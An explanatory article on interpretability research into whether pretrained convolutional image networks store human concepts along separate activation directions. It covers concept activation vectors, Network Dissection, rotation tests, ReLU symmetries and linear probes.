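# Do pretrained convolutional networks separate concepts into distinct directions?

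## The assumption and four versions of it

A convolutional neural network is a machine-learning model, used mostly on images, that passes each image through a stack of layers. Each layer slides a set of small filters, which are grids of learned weights, over the previous layer's output. At each position, a filter multiplies its weights by the values underneath and adds the products, so the result is high where the image matches the filter's pattern. One filter's output over all positions is called a channel, unit or neuron. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) describes a layer's output as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and a third for the channels.

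The activation vector is the list of every channel's value at one position. In a layer with 512 channels, it is a point in a 512-dimensional space with one axis per channel. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of channels, computed by multiplying each channel's value by its weight and adding the results. A single channel is the special case in which all weights but one are zero.

The network trains on images with class labels such as "zebra" or "fire engine", without labels for stripes or redness. Many methods for explaining image classifiers nevertheless assume that the trained network stores such concepts (properties that people can name and label in images) along separate directions. This assumption has several versions, and evidence for a weak version does not establish a strong one.

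### From a direction to a verdict

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a model's "zebra" score depends on stripes. The analyst collects photographs of striped things (30 were enough for one of the paper's tests) and a set of random photographs, runs both through the network and records the activations at one layer. The analyst then trains a linear classifier, which learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector, or CAV, is the vector v at right angles to that boundary, pointing towards the striped side.

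Write f(x) for the layer's activations on image x, and h for the function that turns those activations into the network's score for the class. With v scaled to length 1, the sensitivity of the class to the concept on that image is the directional derivative

S(x) = lim (ε→0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the class score rises when one nudges the activations along v. The TCAV score (for "testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images on which the rate is positive:

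TCAV = (images of the class with S(x) > 0) / (all images of the class)

The score uses only the sign of S(x). Even two random sets of photographs produce a CAV, so Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, using new random photographs each time. They keep a result only if a t-test rejects the hypothesis that the average score is 0.5.

An auditor reads the surviving scores as facts about the model. In two widely used classifiers, Kim and colleagues found that red mattered for "fire engine" and stripes for "zebra", and that the concept "female" was highly relevant to "apron", which they took as a sign of bias. They also examined a model that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a higher grade scored high for the mild grade, and the model often graded mild cases as moderate. The doctor they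 consulted wanted the model to give these aneurysms less weight for the mild grade.

All of these conclusions depend on the name attached to the vector. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) states the assumption that this label completely and accurately describes what the vector encodes. If a vector fitted to striped photographs also responds to red, which the paper calls entanglement, the score mixes sensitivity to stripes with sensitivity to red, and a reader cannot tell this from the score. Nicolson and colleagues built such a case with synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes, in which only triangles could be red. The class "striped triangles" had nothing to do with colour, and the network correctly classified all 2,374 test images that contained one. "Red" still received a high TCAV score for the class. Nicolson and colleagues attribute this to the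 overlap between the vectors for "red" and "triangle". That is the most likely explanation, but perfect accuracy shows only that the network does not need red. Red could still push the network slightly towards the class, which would be enough to produce a high TCAV score.

Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020), in *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, reject the assumption. They argue that there is "no reason to believe it holds" because nobody constructed the network's internal space to have this geometry. They propose concept whitening, which trains a layer to have it. Their objection shows that the geometry isn't guaranteed, but ordinary training might still produce it. Testing whether it does requires first specifying which geometry is meant.

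### Four claims

- *Readable*: some classifier, of whatever kind, can detect the concept from the layer's activations.
- *Linear*: one direction suffices. Project the activations onto it, compare the result with a threshold, and the concept is either there or not.
- *Separate*: the concept has a readout along one direction that rises when the concept appears and does not move when other concepts come or go. A stricter form requires the directions of different concepts to be perpendicular.
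- *Channel-aligned*: each concept has a channel of its own, which responds to it and to none of the others.

Each claim implies the ones above it. If a channel responds to only one concept, it is a direction along which the other concepts don't change the activation. A threshold on that activation then detects the concept, provided the "other concepts" include everything else that varies in the images, and a direction with a threshold is a classifier.

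None of these implications holds in reverse. Suppose stripes push one channel either far above or far below its usual value. A classifier that checks the distance from the usual value can identify every striped image, but no single threshold on the channel separates striped images from the rest, so the concept is readable but not linear. Now suppose a layer has only one channel, to which stripes add 1 and red adds 0.6. The possible values are 0, 0.6, 1 and 1.6, so a threshold of 0.8 identifies the striped images without error. But every linear readout of this layer is a multiple of that one channel and so also changes with red, which means stripes are linear but not separate.

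For the last step, we can give two concepts a channel each and rotate the space by 45 degrees. As Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, every channel now responds to both concepts, but the two directions are still perpendicular and rotating back loses nothing. The concepts are separate but not aligned with the channels, and the mixed channels are called "polysemantic". In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) make a similar theoretical distinction between recovering the variables behind the data up to a linear mixture and recovering one variable per neuron.

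The perpendicular version implies the separate version, because each concept's direction can then also serve as its readout. Channel alignment makes the directions perpendicular only if each concept is also absent from every channel but its own.

The linear claim can hold even in a layer that training has not organised around the concept. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) recall the classical result that a linear readout can recover almost any reasonably smooth quantity from enough random features. In a simulation, they passed two hidden variables through a fixed scrambling step and then into a small network with random, untrained weights. Once that network was about 100 units wide, a linear readout recovered both variables almost perfectly. But the two variables linearly explained only about a fifth of the variance in the wide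 networks' activations, compared with 99% in a network of the same shape trained on the task with a penalty on large weights. The simulation used toy networks, not convolutional ones.

In representation learning, the study of how models can learn useful descriptions of data, "disentangled" describes a goal of training. *Representation Learning* (2012) already set out to "disentangle the factors of variation" behind the data. *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2024) finds no agreed definition. Some researchers require that changing one dimension of the representation change one factor, others require the converse, and most assume that the factors are statistically independent. This usage concerns individual dimensions, so it is closest to the channel-aligned claim, whereas writers on CAVs call concepts disentangled when their directions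 are separate or perpendicular. The independence assumption also fits photographs poorly. Bananas are mostly yellow, so even a perfect shape detector carries information about colour. The separate claim allows this, because it concerns what happens to the readout when the colour changes and the shape stays the same.

### Two concepts in two dimensions

In an example layer with two channels, a plain image gives the activation vector (0, 0). Stripes add (1, 0) to this vector, and red adds (0.6, 0.8). Both added vectors have length 1, so the cosine of the angle between them is their dot product, 0.6, and the angle is about 53 degrees. The table compares two ways of reading stripes from this layer.

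| Image | Activation vector | Projection on (1, 0) | Readout with (1, −0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Striped | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Red | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0 |
| Striped and red | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | 1 |

Projecting on the striped direction itself gives 0.6 for a red image with no stripes, so that readout is entangled with red. A threshold at 0.8 would still sort all four images correctly, so the readout's accuracy would not reveal the problem. The weights (1, −0.75) remove the effect of red. The first weight is 1 because the readout must give 1 on the striped direction, (1, 0), and the second is −0.75 because it must give 0 on the red direction, (0.6, 0.8). This shows that directions can be read separately even when they are not perpendicular.

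Shi and colleagues give the general form. If concept j is present in amount fⱼ and adds fⱼwⱼ to the activations, a readout v for concept i returns

(v · wᵢ) fᵢ + Σ (v · wⱼ) fⱼ + v · ξ

where the sum runs over all the other concepts and ξ is whatever the concepts leave unexplained. The first term is signal and the sum is cross-talk. Using wᵢ as its own readout makes the cross-talk depend on the overlaps between directions. A freely chosen v can cancel it completely, as long as wᵢ is not itself a weighted sum of the other directions. Superposition, the storage of more concepts than a layer has channels, breaks that condition for at least some of them.

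Cancelling the response to red amplifies noise. The vector (1, −0.75) has length 1.25, so equal random noise in the two channels has 1.56 times the variance along it that it would have along (1, 0). If the cosine between stripes and red were 0.99, the shortest readout that cancels red would have length of about 7 and multiply the noise variance by 50. Two such concepts would be separable in principle, but noise would make them hard to tell apart in practice.

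Perpendicular directions avoid this problem, which is a fair reason to want them. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) adopt the strict form in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, where they define concepts as entangled when their CAVs have similar orientations. Kim and colleagues, however, considered it natural for the CAVs of related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, to be "far from orthogonal". If the directions that two concepts add have a cosine of 0.6, the strict form is false, but the looser one may still be true.

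### Encoding and readout directions

The example contains two different vectors for stripes. The encoding direction, (1, 0), is how the activations move when stripes appear. The readout direction, (1, −0.75), holds the weights that detect stripes and ignore red. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas, 2025) argues that each concept needs both. An analyst can use the readout to find where the concept is in an image, and can push the activations along the encoding direction to learn how the prediction responds to more of the concept. As in the example, the paper requires a good readout to give 1 on the concept's own signal and to be perpendicular to the "distractor", meaning variation unrelated to the concept.

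A standard CAV consists of classifier weights, so it is a readout, but the TCAV formula takes the derivative along it as if it were an encoding direction. Suppose the "fire engine" score in the two-channel layer depends on red alone. Its gradient is then (0, 1.25), so its derivative is 1 along the encoding direction of red and, correctly, 0 along that of stripes. Along the stripes readout, scaled to length 1 as (0.8, −0.6), the derivative is −0.75 on every image. The TCAV score is therefore 0, and the auditor wrongly reports that stripes count against fire engines. The "fire engine" score falls because a step along the readout removes red as well as adding stripes, an error that is harder to suspect the better the readout is at ignoring red.

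In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) measured how far apart the two directions lie in real networks. They added concepts to images so that they could compare images with and without them. The concepts were timestamps on photographs of skin lesions, extra brightness in X-rays of hands, and body parts on synthetic birds. They compared the classifier's weights with a "pattern-CAV", which for yes-or-no labels is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, a standard image-recognition network, and on all three datasets, the pattern-CAV was closer to the true direction, while the classifier's weights were better at separating images with the concept from those without it.

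The difference of averages also includes whatever tends to accompany the concept. If 80% of the striped images in the two-channel example were red, against 20% of the rest, the difference would be (1.36, 0.48) instead of (1, 0), and its cosine with the red direction would rise from 0.6 to 0.83, even though the network would be the same. The angle between two fitted vectors therefore depends partly on the photographs chosen to fit them.

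## Rotation tests and comparisons between networks

Of the four claims, only the channel-aligned one implies that a random direction in the layer's activation space, which mixes all the channels, should match human concepts much less well than a single channel does. If the axes of that space are arbitrary, a random direction should do just as well. The first published comparison, from 2013, found no difference between random directions and single channels.

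### Judging directions by their top images

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) compared channels with random directions by inspecting images. They searched a held-out set for the images that gave a single channel its highest values, and for the images with the highest projection φ(x) · v onto a random direction v, where φ(x) is the layer's activation vector for image x. They did this for a convolutional network trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST and for AlexNet, a classifier trained on the 1.2 million photographs of ImageNet.

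The top images for a channel had something in common, such as a round stroke in the lower half of the digit, but so did the top images for a random direction. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the channels are no better than a random set of axes for inspecting a layer. They took this as a reason to doubt that networks disentangle the factors of variation across channels.

This is weak evidence. It consists of a few rows of images per network, with no score, no count of successes and no raters who did not know which rows came from channels. A viewer shown ten digits that are all 2s or 5s will usually find a stroke they share. Networks also tend to give similar images similar activations, so the images that lie farthest along almost any direction will probably resemble one another. Szegedy and colleagues conceded that inspecting the top images does not explain what happens on the rest of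 the inputs.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, illustrate the flaw with an example. Suppose six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a channel responds only to the pets. Its top images all show pets, which are also animals, so "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect score, even though the channel ignores half of the animals. Looking only at top images therefore cannot show that a label is too broad. A score that also counts the animals the channel missed gives "pet" 1 and "animal" 0.5.

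Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 scoring methods with two checks. One check deleted half of a concept's labels at random, and the other added false labels. A sound method should score the damaged labels lower. Judging a channel only by its top images failed, while the overlap score used in 2017 by the study described next passed.

### Network Dissection

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used labelled data in place of the viewer. They merged five existing datasets into Broden, which covers 1,197 visual concepts: scenes, objects, parts, materials, textures and colours. Scene and texture labels apply to whole images, while most others apply to individual pixels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's leg has the labels "cat", "leg" and "black".

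The method treats each channel as an attempt to outline each concept. It first runs all of Broden through the network and records the channel's value at every position in every image. For channel k it then sets a threshold T(k) that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of those positions. Because a channel's map is coarser than the image, the method enlarges the map by interpolation and marks the pixels that reach the threshold. The result is a mask M(k, x) for each image x. If L(c, x) is the set of pixels labelled with concept c, the score is the overlap between the two, or "intersection over union":

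IoU(k, c) = Σ |M(k, x) ∩ L(c, x)| / Σ |M(k, x) ∪ L(c, x)|

The bars denote the number of pixels. The sums run over the images that have at least one label of the same category as c, because an image without texture labels can't be used to test whether a channel detects a texture. The score is 1 if the mask and the labels cover exactly the same pixels, and 0 if they don't overlap at all.

A channel counts as a detector for a concept if its score for that concept exceeds 0.04. If a channel exceeds the threshold for several concepts, Bau and colleagues keep only the highest-scoring one. They summarise a layer by its number of unique detectors, which is the number of different concepts detected by at least one channel. Ten channels that detect lamps therefore add one to the count.

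The cut-off of 0.04 is low. If the channel's mask and the concept each cover 0.5% of the pixels, a score of 0.04 requires only 7.7% of the mask to lie on the concept. That is well above the 0.5% expected by chance, but more than 90% of the channel's strongest responses still fall on something else. Bau and colleagues report that other cut-offs change the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. Still, a "detector" in this sense falls well short of what the channel-aligned claim requires, because a channel can qualify by favouring a concept without responding exclusively to it.

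Human raters gave Network Dissection's labels moderate support. The test used an AlexNet trained on Places205, a collection of 2.4 million photographs of 205 kinds of scene. In the last convolutional layer, conv5, raters accepted a human-written description for 194 of the 256 channels. For those channels, they approved 71% of Network Dissection's labels and 91% of the human descriptions. In the first layer the figures were 37% and 82%, because Broden's colours and textures suit only a minority of the patterns there, and a channel gets no credit for detecting something Broden does not name.

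### Rotating the layer

The score let Bau and colleagues repeat the 2013 comparison properly. They took the conv5 layer of the Places network, whose activation vector f(x) has 256 entries, and drew a random rotation Q of that space. They then dissected Qf(x) as if its entries were channels. Each new axis is a weighted sum of all the original channels. The squares of the weights add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16, and a concept that was represented by a single channel now contributes only weakly to each new axis.

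The rotated layer had 80% fewer unique detectors than the original. If interpretable concepts lay in most directions, it would have had different detectors but about as many. Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, written Q^α, which follow the shortest path from no rotation (α = 0) to the full rotation (α = 1). The number of unique detectors fell as α grew, so directions near the original axes still partly match concepts.

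*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), a longer version of the study, repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two other AlexNets, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places365, a newer set of scenes. Both networks lost detectors. The Places365 network lost more, but it also had more before the rotation.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the best channel for each of five concepts with the best axis of the rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the channel had both the higher overlap score and the more consistent top images. The exception was "head", for which the rotated axis had highly consistent top images but a lower overlap score than the channel across the whole dataset. Someone who saw only the top images would have judged the two equal, which is probably what happened in 2013.

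The paper calls these mixed directions the "best linear-combination detectors", but they were the best of 256 random directions, none of which was fitted to the concept. A direction fitted to labelled heads might detect heads better than both the random directions and the channel.

After a full rotation, a layer still has a fifth of its original number of detectors, even though the new axes are arbitrary. A layer's detector count therefore means little without the count for a rotated copy of the same layer.

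Rotation does not reduce what the network can compute from the layer. The whole network is g(f(x)), where g stands for the layers above. We can replace g with g′(r) = g(Qᵀr), which first undoes the rotation. Since QᵀQ is the identity, g′(Qf(x)) = g(f(x)) for every image. In practice, the next layer's weights can absorb Qᵀ.

Zhou and colleagues checked that training can find such weights. They froze the Places365 network up to the pooling step after conv5, then reset and retrained the three layers above. Accuracy rose from 50.3% to 51.9% with the original activations and to 51.7% with rotated ones. Two layers can therefore be about equally useful for classification even when one has a fifth as many detectors as the other.

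The same algebra limits what the test can reveal about the separate claim. For any readout v,

(Qv) · (Qf(x)) = v · f(x)

If v detected stripes and ignored red before the rotation, Qv does so afterwards. As in the earlier example of a 45-degree rotation, rotating the layer doesn't change whether concepts are separate or entangled, so the 80% drop isn't evidence for or against separation. It also can't support or undermine CAVs, which may point in any direction. A layer whose channels each favoured one concept but also responded to a dozen others would also lose detectors under rotation. The drop does refute the 2013 conclusion that the channels are no better than random axes, at least for this layer and this list of concepts.

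How closely channels match concepts depends on how the network is trained. Zhou and colleagues retrained AlexNet from several random starting points and found similar numbers of detectors each time. Adding batch normalisation, which rescales each channel's values during training, left accuracy about the same (50.5%, against 50.0%) but markedly reduced the number of detectors. They suspect that the rescaling lets the axes turn more freely, which has an effect like that of a random rotation.

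That explanation is incomplete, since ResNet-152, a much deeper network that also uses batch normalisation, had the most unique detectors of the five architectures compared. But it also has many more channels in its last layer, and VGG had the most unique detectors relative to its number of channels. The training task mattered too. A network trained to colour in grey photographs developed almost no colour detectors, presumably because its input contained no colour.

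### Why ReLU singles out the axes

Most convolutional networks use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. It acts on each channel separately, so it distinguishes the axes from other directions. Without this distinction, training could leave the axes arbitrary.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, worked out which changes of axes a ReLU tolerates. They looked for the invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies

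ReLU(Ax) = B ReLU(x) for every x

If A has this property, applying A before the ReLU is the same as applying B after it, and the next layer can undo B. For ReLU, the matrices with this property are those that reorder the channels and multiply each by a positive number. For example, doubling a channel or swapping two channels has the same effect before the ReLU as after it.

Later layers cannot always undo a rotation applied before the ReLU. Consider a layer with two channels and two images whose values before the ReLU are (3, −3) and (1, −5). The ReLU turns these into (3, 0) and (1, 0), which later layers can tell apart. Rotating the original values by 45 degrees, which turns (x, y) into ((x − y)/√2, (x + y)/√2), moves the two images to about (4.24, 0) and (4.24, −2.83). The ReLU then turns both into (4.24, 0), so no later layer can tell them apart.

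Godfrey and colleagues also proved a converse. If every permitted change maps a finite set of rays (half-lines from the origin) onto itself, then each ray in the set lies along a channel axis, in its positive or negative direction. In this sense, the channel axes are the only directions that a ReLU singles out.

This is compatible with the retraining result of Zhou and colleagues, in which a rotation lowered accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points, because they rotated the activations after the ReLU, where the next layer can absorb the change. Godfrey and colleagues rotated the activations before the ReLU, in a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They froze the network up to the altered layer and retrained the rest. Random rotations lowered accuracy significantly more than random reorderings and rescalings did.

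Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, extended this test with a network of the same design that had reached 92% accuracy. They rotated the first layer before its ReLU, froze it and retrained everything above, then did the same with the second layer, and so on up the network. Accuracy fell significantly, and fell further the more layers they rotated. The drop was about as large as if they had never trained the frozen layers.

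The symmetry argument explains why the axes can matter to training, but it does not show that training aligns human concepts with them. The argument can be tested, because without the ReLU the channels should lose their advantage over random directions.

### Layers without a ReLU

Godfrey and colleagues ran that test on three networks trained on ImageNet, dissecting the block outputs of each under increasing rotations. The first was a standard ResNet-50, a residual network in which each block of layers adds its result to its own input and then applies a ReLU. The second was a ResNet-50 that they had trained without that final ReLU. The third was a ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design that also has no activation function on its block outputs.

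The number of interpretable channels fell with rotation in the standard ResNet-50, as it had in AlexNet, but stayed level in the modified ResNet-50. It rose in ConvNeXt, meaning that random mixtures of channels matched Broden's concepts more often than the original channels did. It also rose in a convolutional layer inside a block of the modified ResNet-50.

Both networks without the ReLU had far fewer interpretable channels before rotation, so the level line does not mean that they were interpretable along every direction. Rotation did not lower the count because there was little alignment to lose. It is less clear why the count should rise. The symmetry argument predicts no preference for the channels in such a layer, but an increase under rotation means that the channels are less interpretable than random directions. Godfrey and colleagues do not explain this.

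The comparison between the two ResNets is more informative because they differ by design only in the ReLU. ConvNeXt differs from ResNet-50 in many other ways, so its result alone could have several causes. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) also supports the symmetry argument. It changed the activation function to single out a set of directions different from the channels, and after training, the activations clustered only around the new directions. However, activations could cluster there without each direction representing a concept.

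The 2017 finding therefore holds for only some convolutional networks. It holds for AlexNet's conv5, and Godfrey and colleagues extend it to the block outputs of a standard ResNet-50, so it can hold in a network with both batch normalisation and residual connections. It does not hold for the block outputs of ConvNeXt. Before naming the channels of a newer network, an analyst should check which function, if any, acts on the layer channel by channel, and then dissect a rotated copy for comparison.

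### Do separately trained networks arrive at the same axes?

Network Dissection can match channels only to concepts that someone has labelled. Comparing two networks doesn't require labels. If networks that start from different random weights end up with the same channels, the axes are not arbitrary, whatever the channels respond to. This finding is weaker than the channel-aligned claim, because a channel can recur in every network without matching any concept that people have a word for.

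Researchers can compare two networks by connecting the lower layers of one to the upper layers of the other through a small "stitching" layer, training only that layer and measuring how much accuracy the hybrid loses. Godfrey and colleagues did this with 32 pairs of small CIFAR-10 networks that were about 91% accurate. The hybrids nearly matched the originals when the stitching layer could be any linear map of the channels. Even when it could only reorder and rescale channels, they lost less than about 10 percentage points of accuracy at every ReLU layer but one.

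Much of the difference between two trained networks is therefore in the order and scale of their channels. The gap between the two kinds of stitching shows that the networks also differ in other ways. Many channels in one network have no exact counterpart in the other.

Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, measured the agreement directly. They describe each channel by its list of responses to a fixed set of images. After centring each list on zero and scaling it to length 1, the dot product xᵢ · yⱼ is the correlation between channel i of one network and channel j of the other. The soft matching score is

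s = max over P of Σ Pᵢⱼ (xᵢ · yⱼ)

where Pᵢⱼ is the share of the match given to that pair. The shares cannot be negative, and every channel in a network must receive the same total share. If the two layers have equally many channels, s is the average correlation under the best one-to-one pairing. If they don't, a channel can divide its share among several partners.

The equal totals prevent a wide layer from matching everything. Khosla and Williams give an example in which networks X and Y have three channels each and nothing in common, while Z has six channels that cover both. A simpler rule, which matches every channel to the most similar one in the other network, gives perfect scores to X with Z and to Y with Z. That would suggest that X and Y are alike. Soft matching gives each of these two pairs a score of 0.5.

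Khosla and Williams then applied the partial rotations of the 2017 study to only one network in each pair. The first pairs were two copies of ResNet20, a small residual network, trained on CIFAR-10 from different random weights. In both an early and a late layer, the score was highest on the original axes and fell gradually as the rotation increased. The same happened when they compared ResNet20 with VGG16, and when one network had trained on CIFAR-10 and the other on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. They conclude that networks converge on similar, though not identical, axes, and add that most channels have no apparent meaning.

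Brown and colleagues reached an apparently opposite conclusion in the same year, also with ResNet20 on CIFAR-10. They paired the channels of two networks one-to-one to maximise their total covariance, and averaged the result over all layers. Making the networks up to 32 times wider barely changed this measure. At every width except the narrowest, pairs of untrained, randomly initialised networks matched better than trained pairs. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that training leads networks to the same axes.

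Brown and colleagues also challenged an older argument for convergence. If one reorders the channels of one trained network to match another and then averages their weights, the averaged network works better the wider the two networks are. Some researchers had taken this as a sign that wide networks are the same up to the order of their channels. But Brown and colleagues found that the averaged network also improves with width without reordering, and that even averaging a trained network with a random one does less damage at greater width. Wide networks are apparently more robust to noise, which explains at least part of the effect.

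The two papers use similar scores. For layers of equal size, both look for the best one-to-one pairing of units, though one sums covariances and the other averages correlations. Their baselines differ more. Khosla and Williams compare a trained network with a rotated copy of itself, which contains the same information and differs only in its axes. Brown and colleagues compare trained pairs of networks with untrained pairs, which differ in everything that training changes.

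Both results can be true. In a made-up example, the agreement between two untrained networks is 0.6 both before and after a rotation, while the agreement between two trained networks is 0.4 before and 0.3 after. Training lowers the agreement, as Brown and colleagues found, and rotation lowers it further in the trained pair, as Khosla and Williams found.

Untrained networks can also score high because their random filters probably respond mostly to simple properties such as brightness, so a wide layer contains a close match for almost any channel. Trained channels are more varied, so close matches are harder to find. The comparison with a rotated copy is therefore the better test of whether the axes are special. Comparing trained with untrained networks shows instead whether training makes channels more alike overall, and in these experiments it mostly did not.

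Rotating untrained networks as well would test whether training creates the preference for certain axes. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) found that rotating language models' representations lowered the average correlation very little before training and more as training went on. The difference was still small in fully trained models, where the average correlation was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 after rotation.

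For vision, recent evidence favours shared axes. Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) report in a conference abstract, *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, that axes are consistent between convolutional networks with different architectures and training objectives, and between networks and brains. They published a full paper in 2026. According to de Varda and colleagues' summary of it, the original axes come much closer to the best alignment any rotation could achieve in vision networks than in language models.

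Researchers debate why networks should agree at all. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) attributes shared axes to the task, arguing that a hard task leaves few minimal solutions. Brown and colleagues trained a second ConvNeXt on top of the first two blocks of another, kept frozen, and found that the channels in the later layers matched far better than those of two independent networks. Part of the disagreement between separately trained networks may therefore begin in the earliest layers and carry through to later ones.

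In *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025) tested whether the shared axes are useful. They trained 180 networks on CIFAR-10, pushing some towards the axes of a reference network and others away from them, as measured by soft matching. At every layer, the networks pushed towards the reference were more accurate, and the gap was wider in deeper layers. This fits the idea that some axes suit ReLU networks better than other axes do. But the soft matching score also falls when a layer holds different information, so the networks pushed away may have lost useful information as well as useful axes. A cleaner experiment would penalise only the part of the match that a rotation can remove.

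## Reading concepts out with trained classifiers

Rotation tests compare axes that nobody fitted to a concept. To test the readable and linear claims, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from a layer's activations whether an image contains the concept. The procedure is the one for fitting a CAV, which is the weight vector of a linear probe: they train only the probe, on recorded activations, and keep the network's own weights frozen. A common choice is logistic regression:

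p = σ(w · a + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here a is the activation vector, often averaged over all positions in the image, and p is the estimated probability that the image contains the concept. The weights w form a direction and b sets the threshold, so this probe tests the linear claim. A probe that can fit curved boundaries tests only the readable claim.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

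A classifier's accuracy is measured on new images because a linear classifier can almost always fit its training labels, even random ones, if the layer has at least as many channels as there are training images. High accuracy on new images shows that the activations carry information that predicts the label.

The rest of the network may not use the information a probe reads. Suppose one channel measures brightness and the next layer gives that channel zero weight. A probe would read brightness perfectly from that channel, even though the channel has no effect on the output.

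A probe can also use anything that correlates with the label. Suppose a layer encodes whether a photograph shows a bedroom, but nothing about beds. If 90% of the photographs with a bed show bedrooms, and only 10% of the photographs without a bed do, a probe for "bed" can reach 90% accuracy by using only the bedroom information. Testing the probe on photographs from the same collection will not reveal the error, because they have the same correlation.

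Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the probe may have been trained on too few labelled examples. A linear probe can succeed even on a network with random, untrained weights, so a good score should be compared with the same probe's score on such a network.

### Weighted combinations against single channels

In *Net2Vec*, Fong and Vedaldi (2018) used probes to test whether a concept needs more than one channel. They worked mainly with an AlexNet trained on ImageNet and with Broden, the labelled images used in Network Dissection. Their probes learned 1,189 concepts from image labels (classification) and 682 from outlines (segmentation).

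The classification probe is a logistic regression on each channel's average over the image. The segmentation probe uses Network Dissection's rule that a channel is "on" at the 0.5% of positions where it is highest. It adds up the weights of the channels that are on at a position and assigns the position to the concept if the total is positive. Giving all the weight to one channel reproduces the single-channel test, so the two methods are directly comparable. Because the segmentation probe works with on-off values, only the classification probe tests the linear claim in its strict form.

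The table gives the share of concepts for which the weighted combination did at least as well as the best single channel on validation images.

| Layer | Segmentation | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 91.6% | 87.8% |
| conv2 | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| conv3 | 84.0% | 85.0% |
| conv4 | 82.3% | 87.9% |
| conv5 | 75.7% | 88.1% |

A weighted combination of channels should never do worse than the best single channel, since it could put all its weight on that channel. Fong and Vedaldi traced most of the cases where it did worse to how the weights were fitted. In classification from conv5, 103 of the 133 concepts for which the combination did worse had at most 20 positive training examples. In segmentation, such concepts either had few examples or were very small objects, covering less than 1% of the image on average.

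For some colours, a combination of channels scored up to four times as high as the best single channel. Combining channels improved results two- to fourfold in networks trained on labels, and five- to sixfold in networks trained on tasks that need no labels, such as tracking objects in video. These factors must refer to segmentation, because classification accuracy on a balanced test starts at about 50% and can at most double.

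Fong and Vedaldi estimated how many channels a concept needs by keeping only those of conv5's 256 channels with the largest weights and refitting the probe. Classification stopped improving at about 15 channels for scenes and by 50 for most other categories. Segmentation peaked at 8 channels for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. These counts are upper estimates, since fewer channels might be enough if they were chosen better. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023) uses the figure of 16 for one of its baselines.

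A readout may need many channels even if the concept itself changes only a few. In the two-channel example from the first section, stripes change only the first channel. The clean readout, (1, −0.75), still uses both, because the second channel cancels the effect of red. Some of the 15 to 50 channels may likewise serve to cancel the effects of other concepts. Either way, the result counts against the channel-aligned claim, because a channel that responded to one concept alone would need no correction.

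Some channels also served several concepts. About 15% of the channels in conv1 were the best single channel for at least 20 concepts in segmentation, and a similar share were the best for at least 30 in classification. Some sharing is unavoidable when a layer has fewer channels than there are labeled concepts. Sharing can also arise because a concept has no label. One conv5 channel responded to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows, so it may detect a single concept, "torso of a grazing animal", that Broden does not label.

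### Concepts that fill regions

Net2Vec's probes are linear, so they cannot reveal a concept that no single direction captures. Crabbé and van der Schaar tested for such concepts in *Concept Activation Regions* (2022). They argue that a network has to make its classes linearly separable in its last hidden layer, but does not have to do the same for concepts that cut across the classes.

Their example has four classes. We can give them coordinates in a layer with two channels: tiger (1, 1), zebra (−1, −1), lion (1, −1) and cow (−1, 1). If each class score is the dot product with the class's own coordinates, every animal scores 2 for its own class and at most 0 for the others, so the network classifies all four correctly. But any weighted sum of the two channels gives tiger and zebra opposite values, and likewise lion and cow. The striped pair and the plain pair therefore both average zero,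 so no threshold on the sum can separate striped animals from plain ones.

Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region, which may consist of several separate clusters. They start from N activation vectors pₙ with the concept and N vectors qₙ without it, and define a density at any point h:

ρ(h) = (1/N) Σ κ(h, pₙ) − (1/N) Σ κ(h, qₙ), where κ(h, h′) = exp(−γ²‖h − h′‖²)

The kernel κ is close to 1 for neighbouring points and falls towards 0 with distance, at a rate set by γ. The density is positive where examples of the concept predominate. A support vector classifier with the same kernel draws the region's boundary, using only some of the examples.

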